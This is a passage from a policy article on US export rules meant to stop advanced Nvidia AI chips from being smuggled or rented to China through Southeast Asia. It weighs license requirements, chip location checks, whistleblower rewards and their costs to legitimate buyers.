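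Bangkok Post described a draft of the rule covering Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025, 16 months before the final version. If Washington had adopted the draft immediately, the rule would have come too late to stop the $510 million batch that spring, but it could have stopped the orders that allegedly followed the August audit.

The new rule also left buyers almost no time to stock up, because it took effect three days after its release. The Biden administration's worldwide rule had given four months' notice, and Liaw's texts show him using that time to hurry deliveries.

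The exemption for American companies may be its weakest point. Chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no license for these five countries, as long as the parties meet reporting requirements, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as monthly. The exemption makes sense for Microsoft or Google, which have reputations and property to lose. But Hsu and Lui both ran American companies, and Hsu's operated from an empty office suite. A smuggler could set up another company like that. The monthly reports would then be the main protection, and they would help only if officials read them.

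### Nvidia stops deliveries

Nvidia first responded to the rule by halting shipments. Dell and Super Micro told customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let them deliver their orders, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which relays a Financial Times report. Nvidia was still working out how to comply, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

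A halt of this kind would certainly have stopped Company-1, but it would also have stopped every honest buyer in the country. Huang told the Senate that smuggling happens far down the supply chain, among "our customers' customers' customer", but Nvidia has a lot of control there when it chooses to use it. Within about a week of the new rule taking effect, it was able to stop other companies from delivering finished servers in four countries. Nvidia may not know where a server will end up, but it can have the delivery held until it finds out.

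Huang's testimony in December 2026 differed from his earlier position. Bangkok Post noted in July 2025 that he had previously said there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion. In his testimony, he acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any or broken export law.

### Location checks in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require some way of detecting when advanced chips sent abroad are diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

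By December the measure was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on December 3 to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century. Both chambers still had to vote on the final package, and the president had to sign it.

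The act does not necessarily require chips to report their location, although people often describe it as a tracking law. The version that the House committee passed, which Rehman quotes, lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Super Micro's audits of Company-1 would come close to meeting that description, even though they involved dummy servers. How much the act achieves will depend on what the department chooses, and the committee's version gives it up to a year to impose the requirement.

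The chip industry argued that it could not meet the stricter option. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's technical staff had told him privately that they could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

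Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence two weeks later at least partly supports Foster, because it shows that Nvidia can locate the chips of customers who cooperate. But the bill's sponsors need something that also works on customers who don't, and owners can delete Fleet Intelligence. A mechanism built into the chip's permanent software would be harder to remove, but it would take longer to design and not help with chips already sold.

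Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would encourage insiders to report export violations to the Commerce Department by paying and protecting those who do. It passed the Senate in May 2026 and then went to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). In Taiwan, a Super Micro manager allegedly discovered where the servers were really going and took a share of the commissions. A reward would have given him a reason to report the scheme instead. The Company-1 executive who told Liaw he was "very concerned" might also have gone to the department. A worker who helped pack the dummy servers would know about them and could report them too.

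| Measure | Status on December 4, 2026 | What it would have meant for Company-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's license rule | In force since November 19 | An official would have had to approve its orders |
| Nvidia's location requirement | Announced, with no start date | Missing reports could have blocked later orders |
| Chip Security Act | In the planned defense bill, not yet law | Depends on whether officials choose audits or location signals |
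| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed by the Senate | Any of its workers could have earned a reward for reporting the scheme |

### Who pays for the new checks?

The new US export rule is already causing problems for honest buyers in Southeast Asia. Thailand has more than 60 data centers in operation and about 30 under construction, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. Thailand's vice minister for commerce warned that new projects might not be finished if Washington refuses them chips. One cloud executive quoted by Engadget complained of a "new rule but no guidance on execution" and said nobody knew how to apply for a license.

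Officials could fix the lack of guidance fairly quickly, and a rule that took effect in three days was bound to cause some confusion. Refusals would be more serious, because a company could be left with an expensive data center and no chips to run in it. A buyer with a real site, power supply and customers can prove that it has them. But proving it costs money, and a small Thai company will find that harder than Microsoft, which doesn't need a license.

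Some of the losses are intended. Bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for a project by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, according to The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia*. Aolani had planned to rent the computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The deal was lawful when the companies planned it, but it is the kind the new rule is meant to control.

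Foreign customers may also prefer chips from Huawei if they believe that tracking lets Washington watch or disable their computers. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features in the H20. A few days later, in August 2025, Nvidia argued that putting "kill switches" or hidden access into chips would help hackers and hostile governments.

A location check doesn't need a kill switch or access to a customer's data. Fleet Intelligence only reads information from the servers, and anyone can inspect the code of the program that collects it. But Nvidia's cloud service would still hold a map of AI data centers around the world, which foreign spies would want. A check would expose much less if it measured only signal delays and recorded only whether a chip is in an approved country.

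Smugglers will adapt to whatever checks come into force. They can buy through a country that is not on the list, take servers apart and ship the chips separately, or bribe the person who checks the serial numbers. The Commerce Department has tried to anticipate purchases through unlisted countries. It can add countries to the list, and it has threatened import restrictions and other penalties for governments that tolerate evasion.

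Smugglers adapt, so less should be expected of any single check, but that is a poor reason to have no checks. The alleged scheme already depended on many people keeping quiet. Each new requirement means another person has to lie, and any of them might go to the police. At $287,000 a server, smugglers can afford plenty of extra costs, but they will find it harder to make sure everyone in a growing group stays silent.

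The most serious objection to location checks is that Chinese companies can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. Even a perfect check would not detect this, because the rented chips stay where they are supposed to be. The Thaiger reports that the Institute for Progress expected Southeast Asia to host roughly three quarters of the AI computing power that China uses abroad by the end of 2026.

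The November rule is also meant to close this route. It requires a license when a data center anywhere in the world gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used for export limits on individual chips. That is about 750 H100s, or 94 eight-chip servers. Data centers that already exceed the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license. Those that don't get one face restrictions on future exports. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos.

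Suppliers also have to ask questions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data center will not say who its customers are, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The rule covers indirect access and looks at the ultimate parent, so it still applies if a Chinese company uses a subsidiary.

Even within the limit, a company that used 750 H100s as efficiently as DeepSeek used its chips could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months without triggering the license requirement. It could also rent from several unconnected data centers, each below the limit. This would make it awkward to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for answering users' questions.

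Closing the rental market could make smuggling more attractive. A Chinese developer that loses its rented servers in Malaysia still wants the computing power, and it may pay more for smuggled ones. If the rule works as intended, customs officers and inspectors in Southeast Asia will probably have more smuggling to look for, at least until Chinese chips improve.
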